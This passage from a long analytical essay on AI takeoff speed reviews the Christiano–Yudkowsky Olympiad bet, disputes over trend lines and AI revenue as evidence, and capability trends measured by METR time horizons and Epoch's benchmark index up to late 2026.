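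| Late 2021 | Shulman: use of AI chips will keep growing at enormous rates, and buyers will profit from them | Use has grown enormously. Whether buyers profit overall is still in dispute |

### The Olympiad forecast

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six hard problems over two days. In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano found that they disagreed about how soon an AI would win a gold medal there. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which Christiano wrote in February 2022, sets out the terms of their bet. The bet was on whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest would reach the gold standard under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing challenge for AI developers. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

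The Grand Challenge also required developers to publish their AI before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky thought this was a silly obstacle, and he instead forecast whether the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano invited him to raise his figure, because a higher one would earn him more credit if he was right. Yudkowsky didn't raise it, so Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

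Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. One bit doubles the weight that an observer gives one forecaster relative to the other. Yudkowsky thought an AI gold medal was twice as likely as Christiano did, so a gold would earn Yudkowsky log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit. A commenter thought that doubling anybody's weight over one question was far too much, since neither man had studied it for long. Christiano largely agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote.

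He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, normally problem six, though his rule switched to problem three for certain combinations of topics. This forecast was closer to what he really believed, because gold depends partly on luck. Four correct solutions are sometimes enough for gold, and at least one of the four contests would probably have problems that happened to suit machines.

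In 2024 Google's systems solved four of the six problems, which earned a silver. Christiano had said in advance that silver would not count. The four included problem six, but because that was algebra and problem three was combinatorics, the problem that counted under his rule was problem three, which the systems failed to solve.

AI models reached a gold-medal score at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that a general language model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google announced a similar result. Each model solved the same five problems, just enough for gold, and failed the sixth, so the event given a 4% chance did not happen.

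The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* closed that December, and Christiano confirmed that the answer was yes. Yudkowsky won his bit, but he too had thought it much more likely than not that no AI would win gold. Soon after the market opened in 2022, a trader bet its price down from 58% to 40%, which was still much closer to the outcome than either man's forecast.

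The result is evidence about the speed of AI progress, since mathematical ability arrived sooner than both men expected. Christiano had said that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. But it provides very little evidence about smoothness, because an AI could reach the medal threshold through either steady improvement or a sudden jump.

Christiano had anticipated most of this. He wrote that the forecast barely tested whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving, and that there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Still, a gold medal would have raised his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit AI more than gradual scaling does.

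The way the medal was won weakens that inference. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that the models solved were rated 25 or lower, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems that easy. Google had announced two months earlier that one of its models had solved a problem rated 30, and its specialised system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI therefore counts the gold as a gain in reliability, since the models had one attempt at each problem and wrote five proofs without gaps. That is a modest improvement for 2025, and it doesn't show how smooth progress was over the four years since the forecast.

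### Did the fast-takeoff side commit to anything?

In 2021, Christiano mainly complained that Yudkowsky kept claiming a better track record without making forecasts. He offered to bet on nearly anything, including income from language models, benchmark scores, wages and robotics, and told Yudkowsky to pick the topic. Yudkowsky replied, "I don't think I know a lot about the before-end-of-days". When Ngo asked Yudkowsky what he had predicted between 2008 and 2015 about abilities that would come before general AI, he couldn't think of anything in particular. He said his model wasn't supposed to predict such things.

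Cotra found this strange, because someone who expects the world to end much sooner than other people do should also disagree with them about something that happens before then. Cotra pointed to Yudkowsky's bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that the world would end by 2030. The bet turned out not to be a firm forecast. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later noted that Yudkowsky had called it something of a joke, and that Cotra had relied on a misunderstanding in attributing to Yudkowsky a probability of more than two in three for doom by 2030.

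Yudkowsky answered that both men would predict the next few years by extending any trends they could find, and that his theory only departs from those trends near the end. He also said that some trend usually breaks upwards, but that he couldn't have said in 2015 that it would be Go, so he wanted to bet on a whole portfolio of trends. Christiano said he would accept any way of counting the breaks, but they never drew up a list. The researcher Rohin Shah, who was following the exchange, concluded that the two agreed on basically everything until the final jump, so no bet could distinguish their views before then.

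The complaint is fair but slightly overstated, because Yudkowsky did commit to the Olympiad forecast, to flat world output and to the spending thresholds. A theory can also be true without predicting anything about the years before the event it describes. But then it can't get credit for those years either, and Yudkowsky had repeatedly said that AlphaGo and GPT-3 embarrassed people who reasoned like Christiano. As the two parted on 14 September, Christiano said he could live with a disagreement that had no visible consequences, as long as Yudkowsky stopped claiming that his own view had predicted things well.

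### Curves that look smooth afterwards

Yudkowsky complained that "trend lines permit anything", because after any surprise somebody can find a measure on which it was right on trend. If AI ended the world in three minutes, he said, any survivors would fit a curve through the last three years and conclude that the event had been on trend.

One of his examples was computer speed. In 2000, people were impressed that processors ran at higher frequencies every year, and home computers had become much faster over the previous decade. They did not become much faster between 2010 and 2020. He argued that people made Moore's law appear to continue by changing the quantity they plotted, but that the progress users could notice had mostly stopped.

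Another was the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book estimated that a humanlike mind needs ten trillion operations a second. Moravec's graph showed $10 million supercomputers reaching that speed before 2010 and $1,000 home machines reaching it by 2030. Decades later, Yudkowsky remembered this as a failed forecast of human-level AI around 2010, while Christiano and Cotra thought Moravec had meant the $1,000 machine. The line on the graph was accurate, so their view of how well Moravec had forecast AI depended on which date they took as the prediction.

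Yudkowsky's broadest example was human evolution. He thought a gradualist watching our ancestors 20,000 years ago would have noticed their handaxes and seen no reason to expect moon landings. Christiano answered that brains had been growing rapidly for millions of years by then and culture was already accelerating, so someone extrapolating the right trend would have expected something dramatic within tens of thousands of years. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano, had he been alive then, would have been looking at a different trend.

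This is a problem both for people who call AI progress smooth and for people who call it jumpy, because there are hundreds of things to plot and either side can pick a graph that fits its view. The remedy is to choose the measure before the results come in, as researchers had done for language models. Cotra and Shulman pointed out that the scaling research came before GPT-3 and predicted its performance, using a fixed design and a fixed measure of error. Yudkowsky's objection does not apply to that prediction, but it does apply to claims about how useful a model with a given error will be.

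In Go, a measure chosen before the event revealed a larger jump than Christiano, a gradualist, had first estimated. He and his colleagues argued at length about whether AlphaGo had been a jump, and he first estimated that DeepMind's best program was five or six years ahead of schedule. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano had chosen his unit, based on the handicap stones that stronger players give weaker ones, afterwards to make the jump look small. Christiano replied that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. He then redid the calculation in Elo points, a rating scale on which a given gap means a given chance of winning. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and DeepMind's was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012. That is sixteen years of progress in five, or eleven years ahead of schedule. He subtracted some for extra hardware and for flaws in the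 ratings, and settled on about ten years, roughly twice his first estimate.

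## 2023: GPT-4, shorter timelines and the argument over revenue

In 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that developers could reach general AI by stacking more layers. Within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the model was a bit smarter than he had thought the technology would scale to. In an April interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he added that OpenAI had not published GPT-4's design, so the company might have done more than stack layers.

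If every new model surprises a forecaster in the same direction, the forecaster should have changed their forecast more after the first surprise. Yudkowsky said he was trying to avoid that mistake, and that he was "no longer willing to say that GPT-6 does not end the world".

### How far the timelines moved

That remark is about a model rather than a date, and Yudkowsky has published very little showing how far his dates moved. In a December 2021 essay he called naming particular years harmful to clear thinking, but admitted that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050". In February 2024 he told the journalist Tom Lamont that humanity's remaining time looked more like five years than fifty, and could be two years or ten. His median could therefore have moved by about sixteen years, if it was 2045 in 2021, or hardly at all, if it was 2030.

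In a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, in *paulfchristiano's shortform*, Christiano wrote that he didn't know whether Yudkowsky's timelines were shorter or longer than his own. Another participant was fairly sure Yudkowsky's were shorter, judging mostly by how he acted.

Soares does not appear to have published timeline estimates from before and after GPT-4 that would show a change. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would start putting policy and public communication ahead of technical research. That is consistent with a belief that little time is left, but MIRI also thought that AI safety research was going too slowly, which would justify the same decision on a longer timeline.

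The evidence is much better for AI researchers in general. The research group AI Impacts surveyed them in 2022 and again in late 2023, asking when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for a 50% chance of this moved from 2060 to 2047 in little more than a year, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the surveys. The answers depended heavily on the wording, though. When the survey asked about automating every occupation, the median date moved from 2164 to 2116.

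Christiano said his probability that scaling up deep learning (training large neural networks) would soon transform the world had risen from 25% to 50%. In 2010 he had given about a 5% chance of transformative AI by 2023, and in 2018 about 2%.

The common claim that language models shortened everyone's timelines is well supported for the field and for Christiano. It is plausible for Yudkowsky, but he gave no earlier figure precise enough for comparison.

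### "A weird, near-human space"

Patel also asked Yudkowsky whether the steady improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 made him expect a more incremental takeoff. Yudkowsky said he now thought it "a bit more" likely that AI would stay near human level for a while, with strange results. He said GPT-4 was already spending longer in a "weird, near-human space" than he had really pictured.

He explained this as a failure of imagination. AI was always going to acquire its abilities in some order, but he had thought too little about the period when it would have only some of them, because a system that has them all is much easier to picture. He also said that in 2012 he would not have picked language models as the way forward, and that they had turned out more human-like than he could have justified predicting then.

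Patel asked how this had changed his model of intelligence, and Yudkowsky answered, "Very little." Patel then suggested that recursive self-improvement would be harder for a system whose next version needs another billion-dollar training run. Yudkowsky replied that AI would at some point become better than people at building AI, and that a foom would definitely begin then, if not earlier. Patel asked how long AI would stay at roughly human level before then, and Yudkowsky shrugged.

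Yudkowsky's concession is therefore about how long AI takes to cross the human range, and it goes further than his 2021 remark that the range was a little broader than his old chart showed. His mistake may not have been only a failure of imagination. In 2008 he had suggested that general intelligence might need one last component to become powerful, and a listener who summarised the Patel interview thought he had believed that intelligence barely functions without its complete core. If so, GPT-4 refuted part of his theory, since a system with obvious gaps was already useful to millions of people. But Yudkowsky didn't put it that strongly, and a missing component could still produce a jump later.

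One LessWrong user complained in 2023 that shorter timelines had made people more worried, but that they hadn't been reassured by how different language models were from the AI they had feared. The user thought it would be much harder for such models to foom. A commenter agreed, arguing that an AI trained on human writing can't rewrite its own source code any more than a person can, and would have to pay for a new training run. Another commenter accepted most of the first one's assumptions about computing costs but still expected superintelligence within weeks of human-level AI, because the expense of training would hardly matter once AI could look for better software.

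### Money before takeoff

Yudkowsky thought that investment mattered too. In *Full Transcript*, from his appearance on the Bankless podcast in early 2023, he says that the current technology cannot end the world by itself, but that some of the vast sums going into AI will probably accomplish something. Christiano's theory was that weak AI attracts such investment if it earns a lot, and that the money then pays for research that brings stronger AI sooner.

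He then argued that revenue could help settle the dispute about takeoff. Nearly everyone involved expects explosive growth eventually, so he asked how much AI would earn before it could double world output every year. Gradualists expect general AI systems to be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year by then. The fast-takeoff view implies a smaller figure, but its proponents hadn't said how much smaller.

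Christiano supplied a range for them, from $10 million a year, which he associated with ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, slightly less than gradualists expect. He spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each of the six tenfold increases in that range gets one sixth.

If annual revenue reaches R dollars without a takeoff, the share of the fast-takeoff probability that has been used up is

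f = (log₁₀ R − 7) / 6.

Revenue had a probability of 1 − f of getting this far under the fast-takeoff view, and was practically certain to under the gradualist view. The evidence therefore multiplies the odds in favour of gradualism by 1 / (1 − f). Christiano guessed that revenue from large, general AI models would be about $1 billion in 2023. At that level f is 1/3, so the factor is 3/2. At $100 billion f is 2/3, and the factor is 3.

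Christiano accepted that, until a fast takeoff happens, this test can only count against one. He compared the situation to two people who disagree about when the world will end. Alice expects it at the end of an interval, and Bob expects it at a random moment within that interval. Bob becomes less credible the longer the world goes on, even though no single moment before the end of the interval proves him wrong.

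One commenter restated the argument as "Yudkowsky thought AGI might have happened by now" and pointed out that the same evidence favours people who think AGI is impossible. Christiano agreed with this only if "now" meant a level of revenue, because he wasn't sure he and Yudkowsky disagreed about the year.

### Updating the figures to late 2026

Christiano expected revenue to reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner, and thought that existing technology could earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year without further progress. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later put its annualised revenue at $2 billion for 2023, $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $1 billion in January 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Revenue Run Rate Surpasses $30 Billion as Enterprise Demand Accelerates*. Willison (2026) quotes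 the company's later figures of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, over $30 billion in April 2026 and over $47 billion in May.

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion by 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI ended November at $50 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). OpenAI's revenue alone covers 62% of Christiano's range, for a factor of 2.6. Adding Anthropic's brings the total to $131 billion and the factor to 3.2.

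Christiano also offered to raise the top of the range to $100 trillion, to be more generous to the other side. The table applies both versions to the two companies' combined revenue.

| Date | Combined annualised revenue | Factor for gradualism, range up to $10 trillion | Factor for gradualism, range up to $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $2 billion | 1.6 (38% used up) | 1.5 (33%) |
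| Around the end of 2024 | $7 billion | 1.9 (47%) | 1.7 (41%) |
| End of 2025 | $29 billion | 2.4 (58%) | 2.0 (49%) |
| Oct.–Nov. 2026 | $131 billion | 3.2 (69%) | 2.4 (59%) |

With the wider range, OpenAI alone uses up 53% and gives a factor of 2.1.

How far a factor of 3.2 lowers someone's probability of a fast takeoff depends on where they started. Christiano's probability, about one in three according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, would fall to 14%, while someone who started at 95% would still be at 86%. Christiano's drop should be slightly smaller than this, because AI companies were already earning some money when he gave his estimate.

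Annualised revenue is a projection, and companies calculate it differently. Willison explains that the usual method is to multiply the latest month's revenue by twelve. Landymore writes that OpenAI adds a yearly projection of customers' usage to its income from active subscriptions. The choice of method can matter a great deal to investors. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected a widely reported figure from $70 billion to $50 billion because the higher figure had counted sales through partners in full.

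Christiano warned in 2023 that accounting questions like this could distort revenue, but they hardly affect his result. Putting the $20 billion back raises the factor only from 3.2 to 3.3, because on a logarithmic scale even doubling revenue uses up just another five percentage points. The table's omission of Google, Microsoft and the Chinese developers therefore makes a fairly small difference too.

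The answer is much the same using booked revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). At that rate, it would take in $68 billion a year. Christiano suggested that costs might be a more reliable measure than revenue, since companies may reinvest much of what their AI produces. For Anthropic the two measures are close, since it owes $70 billion for computing and infrastructure over the next twelve months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

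OpenAI's revenue has barely changed for two months, after growing by 50% between the second and third quarters. Christiano's argument depends on the highest revenue reached without a takeoff, so this slowdown does not reduce the factor. It would matter if it were the start of a long plateau, which one of his critics expected.

### Tritium and plate tectonics

The critic was Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work on the same principles as the brain. Byrnes thought a fast takeoff was likely, which he defined as the singularity (the point at which AI transforms everything) arriving less than two years after the basic workings of AGI become common knowledge. He did not count language models as early versions of AGI, and thought none existed yet.

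Christiano was therefore asking how much money a certain kind of ordinary software would make. Someone can believe in fast takeoff without having an answer to that question, and Christiano had treated the lack of an answer as a prediction spread evenly from $10 million to $10 trillion. Byrnes thought this was invalid.

Byrnes compared his belief in fast takeoff to the law of conservation of energy, which does not predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. He said it would be absurd to claim that the law implicitly predicts a half-life between a femtosecond and the lifetime of the universe, with equal probability for each tenfold step, and then to count the measured value against it. A physicist would use conservation of energy to predict the total energy of the decay products, and other knowledge of nuclear physics to predict the half-life. Byrnes said his belief in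 fast takeoff had no more bearing on AI revenue than his belief in plate tectonics did. To forecast revenue, he would look at what the systems could do and how big the markets were.

Christiano replied that takeoff speed isn't independent of earlier software in this way. If AI that falls short of AGI transforms the world before AGI arrives, that is a slow takeoff by definition, and AGI may no longer be the right thing to worry about. So anyone who predicts a fast takeoff is also predicting that earlier systems won't transform the world. Byrnes could say that all his uncertainty lay between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, so lower figures wouldn't change his view, but he would then need to justify that range.

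Byrnes suggested that language models might become about as important as the internet, the car or the printing press, and then level off. That would be enormous by ordinary standards but would change little about how to prepare for AGI. Christiano asked where he expected the plateau to be, and what principle would allow an impact of $1 trillion but rule out $10 trillion. Byrnes said he would have to think about it, and later said, without much confidence, that he expected language models mainly to assist capable people rather than replace them, because of limits in their design that he preferred not to describe. He has since developed this into a fuller case for a sudden new paradigm.

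He also argued that the low end of Christiano's range was easy to predict. The translation industry was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, and tourists had been using machine translation since the 1990s even though it was bad, so nobody sensible would have predicted that AI short of AGI would never earn even $1 billion. He concluded that gradualists deserved little credit for getting this right, and that their controversial prediction, of revenue above $100 trillion, was still untested.

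To quantify this objection, suppose a believer in fast takeoff had always expected AI to earn at least $60 billion before takeoff, and spread the probability evenly from there to $10 trillion. Then only 15% of that probability lies below $131 billion, and the factor falls from 3.2 to 1.2. Most of Christiano's result comes from the low end of the range he chose for his opponents.

Byrnes admitted he was guessing what people in the past would have found obvious. Christiano said it had not been obvious to him that a program trained to imitate text would be able to handle customer support, write marketing copy or help software engineers. He treated revenue as a rough measure of how general such systems were, and thought each further increase in revenue made it less believable that a deep divide separated them from real intelligence. Byrnes replied that anyone surprised by language models should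 change their mind because of what the models could do. He didn't see what else could be learned from the revenue figure after that.

### How much the argument can move anyone

Another participant defended Yudkowsky by distinguishing weak thinking, which earns money but does not grow into general intelligence, from strong thinking, which does. On this account, Yudkowsky had become less certain how much weak thinking could earn, but nothing language models had done undermined the distinction. The participant counted the successful forecast as perhaps two bits of evidence, or a factor of four, for Christiano's view. Someone confident of a fast takeoff could accept an update of that size and remain confident.

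Christiano answered that a factor of two is about as much evidence as people usually get when choosing between realistic views of a messy subject. Ten such factors take a belief from 99.9% to about 50%, so it isn't reasonable to keep ignoring a couple of them every few years. He objected less to people still believing in fast takeoff than to their not saying what could count against it. He asked for a list of tasks that language models would never be able to do.

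Byrnes is right that Christiano can't make up a forecast for his opponents and then count it as wrong. Christiano is right that "fast takeoff" also makes a claim about the time before AGI, and that high enough revenue will refute it. Neither point determines how much someone should update at $131 billion in revenue. A factor between 1.2 and 3.2 is reasonable, depending on what the person expected beforehand, and anyone who didn't write down a forecast can choose the lower end.

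Yudkowsky has a harder time dismissing AI revenue than Byrnes does, because he had predicted that world output would stay on its usual track until the end. In 2021 he also told Christiano that jumps in AI profits mattered to Christiano but not to him. Profits large enough to show in world output would have to matter to him, because they would count against his prediction.

Christiano allowed for one kind of fast takeoff that implies nothing about existing systems, in which AGI arrives so soon that weaker AI has no time to grow large first. That possibility matters more now than it did in 2023. The two companies' combined revenue grew about 4.5-fold between the end of 2025 and late 2026, and another such increase would bring it to about $590 billion in late 2027. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human researchers that year. If explosive growth followed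 within months, it would have begun while AI was earning a small fraction of the tens of trillions of dollars that gradualists predicted, and the takeoff would have been fast by Christiano's own measure.

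## 2024 to mid-2026: how smooth and how fast measured progress was

Revenue is an indirect measure of ability, because it also depends on prices, marketing and how quickly customers change their habits. Researchers have measured ability more directly by giving successive models the same tests. Their results show how fast scores rose, whether the pace changed, and how far any one model scored above the trend.

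### Ability measured in human working time

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks from software engineering and related fields. One task is to pick the shell script out of four files, which takes a person three seconds. Another is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times as fast, which takes a programmer about eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, then had each AI model attempt every task about eight times.

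Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, p is the model's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. So h is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and METR calls it the 50% time horizon. METR then plots h on a logarithmic scale against each model's release date. A straight line on that graph means the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

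A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and it doesn't mean the model can be relied on for two-hour tasks. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than their horizon. If the tasks are five times shorter, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over those six years the horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the doubling time hardly depends on the success rate chosen. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) infers from this that if models complete a task half the time now, they should complete it 80% of the time about fourteen months later.

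The slope is much better known than any single model's horizon. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and a set with many easy ones raises the estimate for every model without changing the slope. In a March 2026 note, METR said the choice of tasks often makes horizon estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to its better programmers, which could make the slope itself wrong.

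### A steeper line without a step

In January 2026, METR published new estimates based on 228 tasks. The table compares them with the earlier ones.

| Models covered | Task set | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | First | 207 days | 166–240 |
| 2019 to late 2025 | First, with later models added | 196 days | 162–223 |
| 2023 to late 2025 | First | 165 days | 129–211 |
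| 2023 to late 2025 | Enlarged | 131 days | 107–161 |
| 2024 to late 2025 | Enlarged | 89 days | None given |

Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 11 (2^(24/7)), and a four-month doubling time multiplies it by 64 (2^6). Starting from ten minutes, the horizon would reach just under two hours in the first case and almost eleven hours in the second.

The trend can steepen this much without any model standing out. Suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to four on 1 January, and developers release a model every two months. The first new model's horizon is then 1.41 times the last one's, instead of the 1.22 times expected from the old trend. That puts the model a month and a half ahead of the old trend, which is easy to miss in noisy data. Each later release adds another month and a half, so after two years the newest model is eighteen months ahead.

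Some of the measured steepening may come from the change in tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the first task set, so about half of the fall from 196 days to 131 came from changing the set. METR considers the enlarged set an improvement but thinks it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulties.

Part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may reflect how task length was used to measure progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses models' results to estimate how hard each task is for AI, and finds that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier for a model than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models covered most of that easier range in 2024. METR estimates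 time horizons of about six minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later.

However, growth stayed fast above the easy stretch. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 320 minutes, which implies a doubling time of a little under four months. That figure is rough, because the interval for Opus 4.5's horizon runs from under three hours to twelve. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

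In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), the researcher Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar verdict using the first task set. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. By then, developers had completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's and greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Greenblatt saw somewhat faster progress as a result, but no very large jumps.

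The theories of takeoff differ most about whether the growth rate will rise again, and the data on this are weak. METR found that an exponential fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). But *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that several growth curves fit the later data about equally well. Assuming exponential growth, it estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months.

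METR was also running out of hard tasks. Its enlarged set had only 31 that take people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on five of them. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above sixteen hours are unreliable. METR introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

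Most jobs also lack the clear instructions and automatic scoring of METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation did.

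That is a serious objection to reading a sixteen-hour horizon as two days of an employee's work, but a weaker one to the trend, because Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier tasks in their study but improved on them at a similar rate. Even if ability at real work is growing more slowly than the benchmarks imply, that doesn't make progress any less smooth.

### One scale for many benchmarks

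METR's graph covers only a narrow range of work. A broader measure has to combine benchmarks, and each is informative for a few years at most. At first every model scores close to zero, and before long every new model scores close to the maximum.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI publishes. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, then chooses the values that best fit

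score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because some models were tested on several benchmarks, the fit can also compare models that have none in common. For example, if GPT-2 and GPT-4 were tested on one benchmark, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 on a harder one, the fit can place GPT-2 and GPT-5 on the same scale. The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates, so any regular growth over time comes from the scores.

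GPT-4's capability is 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5's is 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A fitted line with one bend rises by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast.

The researchers' threshold for detecting an acceleration was a twofold increase, which this one narrowly missed. When they tried the procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The bend is more believable because METR's horizon trend steepened at about the same time, though the two measures cover many of the same models.

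People often credit the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, about five months after the estimated start of the acceleration. They came too late to have caused it, unless the estimated date is wrong. Reasoning models clearly mattered afterwards, since every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A straight line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

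After eighteen months at the faster rate, the best models would be about seventeen months ahead of the earlier trend. As with the time horizon, this lead could build up release by release.

Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on the unit used to measure it. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of METR's horizon rises roughly linearly with capability on their scale. An index that gains the same number of points every year therefore corresponds to a horizon that multiplies by the same factor every year, so progress in the same models looks steady on one graph and explosive on the other.

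### Why a test can jump when the skill does not

A model's score on a single task can jump even when the underlying skill improves gradually. Suppose a task has twenty steps, one mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time (0.9^20). At 97% per step, it succeeds 54% of the time.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Number of steps with a 50% chance |
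|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 97% | 54% | 23 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |

The last column shows how a steady reduction in errors can make the time horizon grow exponentially, since halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can manage. Someone who saw only the middle column might conclude that the model had suddenly learned the task.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* models an AI agent as having a constant chance of failure for each minute of a task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. But METR reports that, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. On many tasks, the model evidently fails because it can't do something specific, rather than because of bad luck over many steps.

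This was the background to a dispute about "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues defined these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict them. In one of their examples, GPT-3 models scored near zero on simple arithmetic problems through several increases in size, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters.

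Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had created most of these jumps. An answer with one wrong digit scored no better than a random one. When they counted how much of each answer was wrong, the same models improved smoothly. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

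Later work supported neither side completely. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's error in predicting text falls below a certain level, even with scoring that gives partial credit. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues trained small models directly on a task and used the results to forecast when larger ones would begin to succeed without such training. The method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation. Some thresholds therefore seem to be real, and developers can sometimes predict them, but not far in advance.

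Scoring that makes progress look smoother is only partly reassuring about takeoff. A cyberattack that fails at its last step does no damage, so all-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to judge consequences. Gradualists can point to rising reliability as a warning, but only if somebody is measuring it.

### Jumps measured in months

The size of a discontinuity can be measured by how long the old trend would have taken to produce the same gain. This measure depends less on the choice of scale than the height of the step does, but it still depends on which past period is used to define the trend.

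The choice of slope changes how far ahead of the trend the first reasoning models appear. Among the notable models that Ho and colleagues list, the best before September 2024 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.81. Less than three months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini reached 2.16. That gain would have taken a year at the slope from before April 2024, which puts o1-mini about nine months ahead. At the slope from after April 2024, the lead is only about three months.

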